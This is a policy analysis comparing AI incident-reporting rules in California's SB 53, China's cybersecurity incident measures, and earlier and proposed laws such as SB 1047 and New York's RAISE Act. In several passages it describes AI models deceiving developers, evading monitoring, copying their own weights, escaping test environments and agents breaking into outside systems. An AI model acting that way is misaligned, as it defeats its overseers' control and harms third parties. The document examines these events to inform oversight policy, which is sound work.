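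Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. The industry groups still considered a three-month cycle unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might try to steal the documents.

### Penalties and the federal alternative

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. The same maximum applies to a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

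A developer owes the penalty for breaking these rules, not merely because its model hurt people. San Francisco Public Press calculated that $1 million for a disaster with 50 casualties comes to $20,000 a life, but SB 53 does not set a penalty for the disaster itself. Other laws on injury and damage still apply, because the act's duties add to those under other laws.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. Industry groups nonetheless called it excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations, which they did not get. The penalty clause covers only *large* frontier developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

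SB 53 also lets developers meet the state duty by following a federal standard. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply with the designated standard, California treats it as compliant to the extent that it meets that standard. Failing to meet the standard violates the state law. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

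The federal rule does not have to require any report to California. If such a rule existed and the companies chose to follow it, California could still enforce the duty but might receive no reports unless federal officials shared theirs. OpenAI had argued in a letter to Newsom that the state should accept compliance with federal or international frameworks, according to San Francisco Public Press. The Legislature accepted only federal ones, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not satisfy the duty to report to Cal OES. The clause has little effect for now because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Mission Local noted in September 2026.

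### How the text changed in 2025

The reporting duty was a late addition to SB 53. AGORA dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025, while MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* gives February. According to MultiState, the bill at first mainly protected whistleblowers, and some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting requirement. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added one after Newsom's working group published its final report in June. The July text was much broader than the one Newsom signed.

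| | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Weights accessed, altered or taken | Reportable in itself | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
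| People killed or seriously injured, for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks, for a catastrophic risk | Model conducts or assists in one | Model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Harm added together, for a catastrophic risk | From a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | From a single incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days, and 24 hours for imminent danger |
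| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarized confidentially for Cal OES |

Legislators made these changes in stages. At the July hearing, the Assembly committee added the 24-hour alert and the annual public summary, and proposed yearly audits by outside firms from 2030. The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which decides behind closed doors whether costly bills proceed. It came out on 29 August with weaker terms, according to San Francisco Public Press, and amendments on 5 September weakened it again by requiring an injury before developers had to report stolen or altered weights. The September amendments also cut the casualty figure from 100 to 50, one of the few changes that broadened the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, had questioned Wiener about the figure of 100, and his communications director, Erik Mebust, later explained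 that "we had to pick a number."

The committee's September analysis lists the restriction of some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm" among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same list includes a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of the outside audits. Lowering the casualty figure did little to offset the other changes, because it affects only the two categories that use the definition of catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights now has to be reported only if it results in injury, and loss of control no longer has to be reported if it causes only property damage. Both of these events are much more likely than a disaster with dozens of victims.

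It is unclear who asked for each change. Mebust said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet. Wiener's staff declined to answer questions from San Francisco Public Press about individual edits. The switch from the Attorney General to Cal OES has no published explanation. One possible benefit is that a company may write more freely to an emergency agency than to the official who can sue it, though Cal OES may forward what it receives.

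The Assembly passed the final bill by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 37 to 0.

### The case for a narrow list

Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener argued that SB 53 could become law and that companies could follow it. In his statement to the Assembly committee, he said it would require companies to report "carefully defined critical safety incidents". At the September hearing, he called the bill "very light touch" and argued that it would protect innovation, because a serious accident with no rules in place would provoke a much harsher reaction.

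In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025), Newsom presented the law as a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry grow. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that it would turn practices the leading companies already followed into legal duties, and that without such duties competition might tempt companies to disclose less. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that the law would generate evidence for later rules, since nobody yet knows what all the harms of AI will be.

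The political part of this case is strong, because the governor, who had vetoed one AI safety bill, signed the next, and California gained a reporting duty it would otherwise not have had. It is not publicly known whether he would also have signed a bill requiring reports of stolen weights before anyone was hurt. The working group he convened had advised starting with a tightly defined list, which supports Wiener's approach, but a rule requiring reports of every theft of frontier weights would also have been short and tightly defined.

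The argument that companies can apply the list holds for some items. A company can usually tell whether someone has died or been injured, although it may struggle to prove that its model was the cause. For deception, however, the amendments added the condition about materially increased catastrophic risk, which made the rule narrower and harder to apply. The July version required only that the model had deceived its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. An engineer could check that in the logs more easily than anyone could estimate how much the risk of a catastrophe had increased.

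Wiener and Newsom's office have also described the law as a first step. After the summer's break-ins, a spokesperson for the governor told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Under the act, the Department of Technology gives yearly advice on updating the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not that of a critical safety incident. Even a recommended change would need a new act, because the amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation. A legislator can propose a wider definition of a critical safety incident at any time. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI itself called for stronger safeguards in the law in August 2026.

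### The first months in force

No company is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report. This is weak evidence about the number of incidents, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

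These remarks are among the few public signs of how Cal OES interprets the four categories. The agency's page about the law links to the portal and the bill but doesn't explain what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means or when a model is out of control. SB 53 expressly empowers Cal OES to adopt regulations only to designate federal alternatives. The agency could still publish informal guidance, and it is well placed to do so because it decides how to handle the reports it receives. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and others, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also concludes that the state will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since moved to Cal OES.

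Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the working group's report, told CalMatters that the law's practical effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they get. His research group at Stanford had recently found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly reported incidents, so most of them had little practice at reporting when SB 53 took effect. If a company reports nothing, Cal OES has no direct way to check whether an incident has occurred. It relies on the company's own judgment, an employee willing to speak, or a member of the public noticing the incident.

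## China's duty to report cybersecurity incidents

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures require a developer to work out how badly a network was harmed and how many people were affected, whereas SB 53 requires it to work out what its model did. The measures' 14 articles do not mention artificial intelligence, but an AI developer must follow them as a network operator, and it usually has four hours to make its first report.

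### Harm to a network, whatever the cause

An event is a cybersecurity incident if it harms a network or its data and applications and also has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause hardly matters. Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a reprint of the CAC's answers to reporters, gives an open-ended list of causes that includes human action, cyberattacks, vulnerabilities, software or hardware faults, and force majeure. An AI agent's deletion of a company's records can therefore meet the definition as easily as a hacker's attack or a flood can. The company does not have to establish whether the agent malfunctioned or somebody misused it before reporting, which helps when it has only hours to report.

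The definition covers only incidents that affect the state, society or the economy. According to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, this requirement limits the measures to incidents that damage the public interest, rather than any security incident a company may suffer. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) gives online fraud against individuals as an example of what the measures do not cover.

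The harm must also have happened. If an agent attacks a firewall and fails to get through, the company has nothing to report because the network was not harmed. A near miss may come under a different rule, the Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Companies that process network data must report within 24 hours if they discover risks in network products or services, such as security defects or vulnerabilities, that threaten national security or the public interest. As Latham & Watkins points out, these risks need not have materialized. A flaw that let any chatbot user read other people's conversations could plausibly qualify if serious enough. It is much less clear that a model's tendency to evade its developer's monitoring is a "security defect", since the phrase fits a bug in a product better than the behavior of a trained model.

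### Why an AI developer is a network operator

The duty reaches so many companies because Chinese law defines a network very broadly. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by a Chinese law firm, traces this breadth to the Cybersecurity Law, which defines a network as any system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information according to set rules. The computing cluster a company uses to train its models is therefore a network, as are its internal test machines and the servers that run its chatbot. This makes a developer a network operator before it has released anything, so the EU's difficulty with research models does not arise.

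A foreign developer has no duty to report if it neither runs a network in China nor provides services there through one. But if its model damaged a Chinese network, the authorities could still pursue it under Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law, which applies to foreign organizations and individuals that endanger China's cybersecurity. They could also freeze its assets if the results were serious. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), which a Beijing law firm wrote for Japan's trade promotion agency, explains that this power no longer depends on harm to critical infrastructure.

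An operator has to report incidents on its own network. CMS describes the duty as starting when an operator learns of an incident "involving its own company". Suppose an agent belonging to one Chinese company breaks into another's servers and destroys data there. The company that lost the data must report if the damage is large enough. Unless its own network was also harmed, the company that built and ran the agent does not appear to have the same duty, even though it holds the logs that would show what the agent was doing. It might have to tell the police, because operators must promptly report suspected crimes, but it may not see an agent's unplanned behavior as a crime. In the EU, by contrast, the model's provider must report once it reasonably suspects that the model was involved.

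A company that outsources its cybersecurity or system maintenance remains responsible for reporting incidents. It must require its contractors, by contract or other means, to tell it promptly about incidents and help it report them. If a hospital uses an AI company's agent to maintain its servers, the hospital reports to the authorities, and its contract should oblige the AI company to tell it when the agent causes an incident.

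### Four grades of severity

The measures come with guidelines, adapted from a 2023 national technical standard, that sort incidents into four grades: particularly major, major, relatively major and general. English translations of these names vary. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025) uses "major" for the third grade, while most other firms use it for the second. The names here follow Latham & Watkins. The table gives the minimum for each of the top three grades.

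| Type of damage | Particularly major | Major | Relatively major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure stops completely | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Main functions of critical infrastructure stop | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Disruption of essential services such as water, electricity or transport | Half the population of a province, or 10 million people | Half the population of a city, or 1 million people | 30% of the population of a city, or 100,000 people |
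| Personal information leaked | 100 million people | 10 million people | 1 million people |
| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan (about $14 million) | 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) |

"City" here means a prefecture-level administrative region, which usually includes the surrounding countryside. Sources disagree on one row. For the relatively major grade, JETRO gives thresholds of 30 minutes if critical infrastructure stops completely and two hours if its main functions stop, whereas Latham & Watkins and Mayer Brown both give 10 and 30 minutes. The two firms are probably right. JETRO lists the same pair of figures for harmful content on a hacked website, so its infrastructure figures may be a copying error.

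An incident needs to pass only one of these thresholds to reach a grade. Some criteria have no numbers, such as a long interruption of an important system or a serious threat to social order. The general grade covers all other incidents that pose some threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. Separate numerical thresholds apply when an attack on a website or platform spreads illegal or harmful information.

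Leaks of sensitive data have their own criteria. Chinese law singles out "important data", whose loss could harm national security, the economy or the public interest, and "core data", the most sensitive part of it. Mayer Brown says that any leak or theft of important data is at least a relatively major incident, and any leak or theft of core data is at least a major one. According to Zhong Lun and JETRO, the leak must also pose a correspondingly serious threat to national security and social stability. Their reading leaves the operator more room for judgment, which would matter for a theft of model weights if the authorities treated weights as important data.

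The personal information row is the one most likely to apply to a consumer AI company. JETRO thinks Japanese companies in China will rarely have to report, because they handle limited amounts of personal information and important data. But a popular chatbot stores conversations from many millions of people, and a single badly configured database could expose more than a million people's conversations.

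China's economic thresholds are far lower than California's. SB 53 counts property damage towards a catastrophic risk only above $1 billion, more than a thousand times the 5 million yuan that makes an incident relatively major in China. If an AI agent wiped a customer's databases and restoring them cost 6 million yuan, the customer would probably have to report the incident. It is less clear whether a company must report losses that stay inside it, such as computing time wasted on a training run ruined by a software fault. The guidelines include the size of the loss as a criterion in its own right, which suggests that a large private loss is enough. But the definition of an incident also requires a negative effect on the state, society or the economy, and a developer could argue that a private loss has no such effect.

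### Whether the lowest grade must be reported

Law firms disagree about whether operators must report general incidents. Latham & Watkins concludes that an operator would "technically" have to report these within four hours too, because the deadlines do not depend on the grade. Mayer Brown, Zhong Lun, CMS, Bird & Bird, JETRO and Morgan Lewis treat the duty as starting at the relatively major grade. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, also describes the duty as covering incidents classed as "Relatively Severe or above".

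The text supports the majority reading. In the full translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, Article 4 first requires an operator that learns of an incident to compare it with the grading guidelines, and to report it under the procedures that follow if it is "major, critical or significantly critical". Those are the translator's names for the top three grades, so "major" here again means the third-highest. The deadlines come after this sentence and apply to the incidents it describes. JETRO reads the article the same way and says expressly that it does not cover general incidents.

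On balance, Article 4 should decide the matter because it is the more specific provision, but Latham's reading is understandable. Article 2 requires operators to report cybersecurity incidents "under these procedures" without mentioning grades, and the definition in Article 12 includes incidents of every grade. The CAC's answers to reporters, as Huanqiu reprinted them, set out the deadlines without specifying which grades they apply to, so a lawyer who worked mainly from those answers could easily conclude that operators must report every incident. The official reporting form, which JETRO reproduces from the CAC's WeChat channel, also has a box for general incidents. This is weak evidence, because the authorities may want to accept voluntary reports, and an operator may grade an incident as general at first and revise the grade later.

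An operator that grades an incident as general may still have to report it under other rules. Zhong Lun notes that securities, futures and medical institutions have their own rules, and Mayer Brown warns that sector rules may cover incidents below the measures' thresholds. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which may matter more to AI companies, requires a company to notify the authorities and the people affected when personal information has leaked or may have leaked, however few people are involved. The company need not tell those people if it has effectively prevented the harm, unless the authorities order it to. A leak of 900,000 users' conversations would fall below the measures' personal information threshold but still require notification.

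### Routes and deadlines

Which body receives the first report depends on who runs the network. If the incident is major or particularly major, that body must report it to the national authorities within a further time limit.

| Network | First report goes to | Deadline for the operator | Onward report for the top two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The government department that protects the infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour | To the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
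| Central state bodies and units directly under them | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | To the CAC within 1 hour |
| All other networks | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | To the CAC within 1 hour, with notice to other departments at the same level |

The reporting times are upper limits, and operators should report sooner if they can. According to Bird & Bird, the limits run from when the operator discovers or becomes aware of the incident. The limits for passing a report onward apply to the authorities that receive the first report, according to the CAC's answers, although JETRO's table presents them as applying to operators. Article 10 holds those authorities and the responsible officials accountable if they do not follow the procedures.

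An AI developer will normally have four hours to report an incident. The one-hour limit is for critical information infrastructure, and Latham & Watkins explains that an ordinary company becomes an operator of such infrastructure only once the authorities have notified it. DeepSeek, for example, is based in Hangzhou, so unless it has received such a notice, it would report to the cyberspace office of Zhejiang province. If a power company used one of DeepSeek's models to help run the grid and the model caused a blackout, the power company would have one hour to report it.

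Suppose intruders copy the conversations of 12 million users from a chatbot company in Shanghai, and its security staff discover this at nine in the morning. The incident is major because it involves more than 10 million people. The company must report it to Shanghai's cyberspace office by one in the afternoon, and that office must tell the CAC by two. The same theft would not be a critical safety incident in California, because the state's list of such incidents does not include stolen conversations. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have up to five days to report it if its model was involved and the theft counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

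Operators can report by calling 12387 or through a website, email, fax or two WeChat channels. Organizations and members of the public may use the same channels, and the measures encourage them to report incidents of the relatively major grade and above. Reports from outsiders are one of the few checks on an operator that grades its own incident too low, because nobody outside the operator has to approve the grade.

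### What a report contains

A full report has eight parts:

1. the organization's name and basic facts about the system affected
2. when and where the incident happened or came to light, its type and grade, the harm so far, and what the operator has done about it, with the amount, method and date of any ransom demand
3. how the incident is likely to develop and what further harm it may do
4. a preliminary analysis of the cause
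5. leads for tracing the source, such as possible attackers, their route in and the weaknesses they used
6. planned measures and any request for help
7. how the operator has preserved the scene
8. anything else it ought to report

Sources interpret the seventh item differently. Latham & Watkins and Mayer Brown describe it as the security measures in place, and China Law Library translates it as environmental protection at the site. Bird & Bird, CMS and JETRO take it to mean protecting the scene of the incident, which makes the most sense next to an item about tracing attackers. For an AI developer, preserving the scene presumably means keeping the logs, the version of the model involved and the state of the machines it ran on.

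If an operator cannot yet establish the cause or likely course of the incident, it may send the first two items and add the rest later. The deadline for the rest is uncertain. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours, JETRO gives 72, and the law firms Mayer Brown, Bird & Bird, Zhong Lun and Latham & Watkins say only "promptly". A note on the form that JETRO reproduces also mentions 72 hours, so that figure may come from the CAC's practice rather than the measures. A company that plans for 24 hours will be safe on any of these readings. The operator must also report significant new developments.

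Within 30 days of finishing its response, the operator must send a summary report through the same channel. The report covers the causes, the emergency response, the harm, who was at fault, corrective measures and lessons learned. The EU's Code of Practice does not require the final report to identify who was at fault.

The form has boxes for the type of incident, including malicious programs, cyberattacks, data security, equipment failure, breaches of operating rules, latent security risks, abnormal events and force majeure. It has no box for AI incidents and no field for the model's name or the safeguards that failed. A developer whose agent had damaged a network by itself would have to choose "abnormal" or "other", or treat the event as an equipment failure, and explain the model's part in the free text.

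### Penalties, and leniency for those who report

The measures leave penalties to higher-level laws. Under Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the authorities can fine a company as soon as it violates its basic security duties, which include reporting incidents. Before the amendment, they could do so only if the company refused to correct the problem or had caused harm. If the violation has seriously harmed cybersecurity, for instance through a very large data leak, the fine can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the company and 1 million yuan for the managers and staff responsible. When the incident involves personal information, Zhong Lun notes that the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. Under the measures, operators and responsible individuals face heavier penalties if they report an incident late, incompletely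 or falsely, or conceal it, and serious harm follows.

China's rules can make individuals liable, whereas SB 53 penalizes the developer. An engineer in China who discovers an incident at night and waits for a manager's approval before reporting it risks a personal fine. This should speed up reporting, though it might equally encourage staff to understate the severity of incidents.

Under Article 11 of the measures, an operator may receive a lighter penalty, or none, if it took reasonable and necessary precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. The authorities decide case by case, and it appears that an operator must meet all four conditions. Article 11 therefore gives companies with sound security a clear incentive to report. It gives less incentive to companies with poor security, which fail the first condition however they respond, although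 the authorities may most need to hear about incidents at those companies.

Other provisions partly close that gap. Article 73 of the amended Cybersecurity Law refers to the leniency rules in the Administrative Penalty Law. These rules reduce the penalty for anyone who volunteers information about a violation that the authorities have not yet discovered, and waive it for minor, harmless violations that the offender corrects promptly. It is unclear how much companies trust these promises.

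### The statutes behind the measures

The measures are departmental rules based on several laws. The most important is the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, which obliges operators to have an emergency plan, act on it when an incident occurs and report the incident to the authorities. The legislature amended the law on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, and renumbered its articles, which is why the CAC's answers cite Article 25 for this duty while JETRO cites Article 27. Article 29 of the Data Security Law adds a duty to report data security incidents and notify users, and Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law covers leaks of personal information. The measures are also based on the regulations on critical information infrastructure.

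These laws required companies to report incidents but, according to Bird & Bird, provided no common procedure, no standard way to classify incidents and no central channel. According to Digital Policy Alert, the CAC published a draft of the measures in December 2023 and took comments until January 2024. It adopted the final text 20 months later. The duty to report was not new, but the thresholds and deadlines changed what companies have to do in practice, since they can hardly meet a four-hour limit without staff on call.

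The parent law's purpose also helps to explain why the definition refers to harm to the state and society but does not mention individual victims. Article 3 of the amended law commits cybersecurity work to Communist Party leadership and a "holistic approach to national security", in the translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

### No binding duty specific to frontier models

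The 2025 amendment added Article 20, the Cybersecurity Law's first article on artificial intelligence. Under it, the state will support basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, build up data and computing resources, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. JETRO reads the article as a statement of principle that places no direct legal obligation on companies. The article does not require any reports, though a future rule on AI incidents could rely on its passage about monitoring and supervision.

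No other binding Chinese rule of 2025 or 2026 appears to create a reporting duty specific to frontier models, and no provision makes loss of control reportable in itself. Rules on generative AI services, in force since 2023, require providers to report unlawful content to the authorities, but they concern what a model produces for users.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, deals with AI risks much more directly. It treats loss of control as a risk that developers should prevent. It encourages developers and service providers to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and safety incidents, and it calls for emergency plans for AI incidents. But the framework is voluntary and sets no deadline or threshold for reports, so a developer that does not report an incident may not be breaking any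 law. The framework's main effect on reporting may come later, if the authorities turn some of its recommendations into binding rules.

### One fast channel for every network

The CAC gave three reasons for the measures in answers that Huanqiu reprinted. Prompt reports let the authorities respond before harm spreads, the reporting duty in the Cybersecurity Law needed detailed rules, and the United States, the EU, Australia and India had already introduced mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. Zhong Lun reports that Yan Hanbing, deputy chief engineer of the national computer emergency response center, also cited increasingly frequent attacks on important Chinese institutions by state-linked and other persistent hacking groups, and the significant harm done by data breaches.

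Speed is the strongest part of this case. Even on the slowest route, the CAC should know of a major incident within five hours of its discovery. If malicious software is spreading between companies, whoever or whatever released it, a warning after five hours may still protect some of them, while one after 15 days will protect very few. Except where sector rules apply, a single reporting channel also means a company does not have to work out which regulator is responsible while its systems are failing.

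One advantage of China's approach is that the authorities can learn of damage by an AI agent even if the operator does not know AI was involved, because the duty to report depends on the damage. Reports in the EU and California depend on someone connecting the event to a model, which may take weeks. Both regimes also exclude models below a computing threshold or presumption, which attackers may not need to reach. In China, a breach of a hospital's records by a small open model is as reportable as one by the most capable model.

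This channel classifies incidents by their size, but the most informative AI incidents may be small. If a model copied itself to an outside server and did nothing else, it might disrupt no service, leak no personal information and cause almost no financial loss. Under the guidelines, this would probably be a general incident at most, so the operator would not have to report it, even though engineers would want to know how the model did it.

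Even when the damage is large enough to require a report, the authorities may not learn much about the model, because the victim files the report and usually has no access to the developer's logs or tests. The CAC can investigate and demand more, but the measures do not require the developer to volunteer an explanation. Aggregating reports will not help much either while the form has no category for AI, since officials would have to search the free text to find related cases. Adding a box for AI involvement and a field for the model's name would be a simple fix and would not require the CAC to change the grades. Extending the duty to the developer of the model that did the damage would be a larger step, because companies would have to answer for incidents on networks they do not run.

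## Whether companies should report before harm occurs

Under all three laws, a company might not have to report a model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing. Reformers consider this a serious mistake. Their view gained support in California after the break-ins of summer 2026, when the governor, who had vetoed a broader reporting duty, began to ask for one. Defenders of the narrower rules reply that regulators would learn little from many minor reports and that companies would become more guarded.

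### The case for early reports

A report filed after people have died can help investigators, but it comes too late to warn the victims. Under SB 53's catastrophe category, companies would report only after a catastrophe had occurred. If a company instead had to report that its weights had been stolen or that a model had evaded its monitoring, Cal OES could warn other developers, and the police could look for the thieves before they used the model.

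A list limited to severe harm may also produce almost no evidence. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and disasters are rare, so years could pass without a report. Legislators would not be able to tell whether the models were safe or the companies had been lucky. According to Mission Local, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August 2026 hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when the Legislature passed it. If the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy, a lack of reports would be a weakness.

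Near misses are more common than disasters, so regulators can learn from them sooner. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore counts as an incident any event that harmed someone in the real world or could have done so, which is consistent with the safety science literature. Researchers can use this definition to decide what to study, but it is much harder for a company to use it to decide what to report, because almost any malfunction could have caused harm in some circumstances. The paper does not suggest that its definition is ready for practical use, and notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

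It also matters which near misses companies report. BP's Texas City refinery had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. Overfilled equipment and releases of flammable vapor were better signs of the danger, but managers paid less attention to them. The AI equivalent of a personal injury rate might be a count of chatbot complaints, which would be little help in judging whether a model could escape its test environment. Reformers mostly want reports of escapes, stolen model weights and defeated controls, because these could precede a disaster.

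Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Outsiders are unlikely to notice when such a model misbehaves, unless it attacks them. A duty to report only after injury therefore works worst for these internal models, because the government has the least information of its own about them.

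A reporting duty might also make companies look harder for incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. This is probably the best evidence so far that reporting an incident with no injuries can help other companies. However, OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, so it does not prove that a legal duty would have worked better.

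### Two bills that did not wait for injury

California nearly had a wider duty. In the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024, an "artificial intelligence safety incident" was one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, accidental release, unauthorized access to or escape of a model's weights
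- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or autonomous conduct, or other comparably grave harm. A developer had 72 hours to report an incident to the Attorney General, even if nobody had been hurt.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mostly for reasons unrelated to this definition. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) attributed the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also feared that the bill's fixed computing threshold would come to capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying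 capabilities more efficiently. Eight members of California's congressional delegation had urged a veto and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", Mission Local reported. Legislators in several states then shifted away from liability and toward transparency.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He is probably right, because the agents did things nobody had asked for and the controls meant to isolate them failed. OpenAI could still have argued that the episode did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. SB 1047 therefore required a judgment much like the one that makes SB 53's deception category hard to apply, but for a much longer list of events.

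New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a similar definition. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered any known critical harm, and the same kinds of event as SB 1047 if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm. A critical harm had to involve at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The deadline was again 72 hours.

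Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to SB 53. According to a comparison by KPMG (2026), both laws include the same three kinds of dangerous conduct in their definitions of risk. New York's list of reportable incidents also largely follows California's, so New York gave up most of its wider duty but kept the short deadline.

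| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| Model acts without a user's request, nobody hurt | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable only if it deceives its developer and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
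| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The act also created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer covered by both laws will have three days to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California, unless there is imminent danger. In practice, California may learn of incidents sooner, because a company that has already written a report for New York has little reason to delay sending California a copy.

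### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called in August 2026 for California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget, OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", this definition would include near misses, and the monitoring requirement would extend to unreleased models.

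OpenAI asked for monitoring, but the passage Engadget quoted does not call for companies to report what they find. The proposal's definition also requires danger to a third party's information, so it would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not a model that disabled its developer's monitoring or copied its own weights without touching anyone else's systems. OpenAI asked for stronger security during development to stop models from circumventing internal controls, which might prevent some of those events but would not alert the state to them.

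Newsom's order of 18 September went further, directing the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom asked how to expand the incidents that companies must report to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. He also sought recommendations on outside evaluators, independent verification of companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency. The order was a considerable reversal. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had contained a kill switch requirement, and a few weeks before the order his office had answered criticism of the veto by pointing to SB 53.

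While the agencies worked, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* on 10 November. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors expect incidents in which models exploit software flaws or enter outside databases to become more frequent and consequential. They call SB 53 a critical first step, and they are more cautious than Newsom's order because they want the state to implement the present law well while it prepares to strengthen it.

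The agencies' own report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. Outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it. The Governor's press release for the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The release proposes to expand incident reporting but does not list the events companies would have to report.

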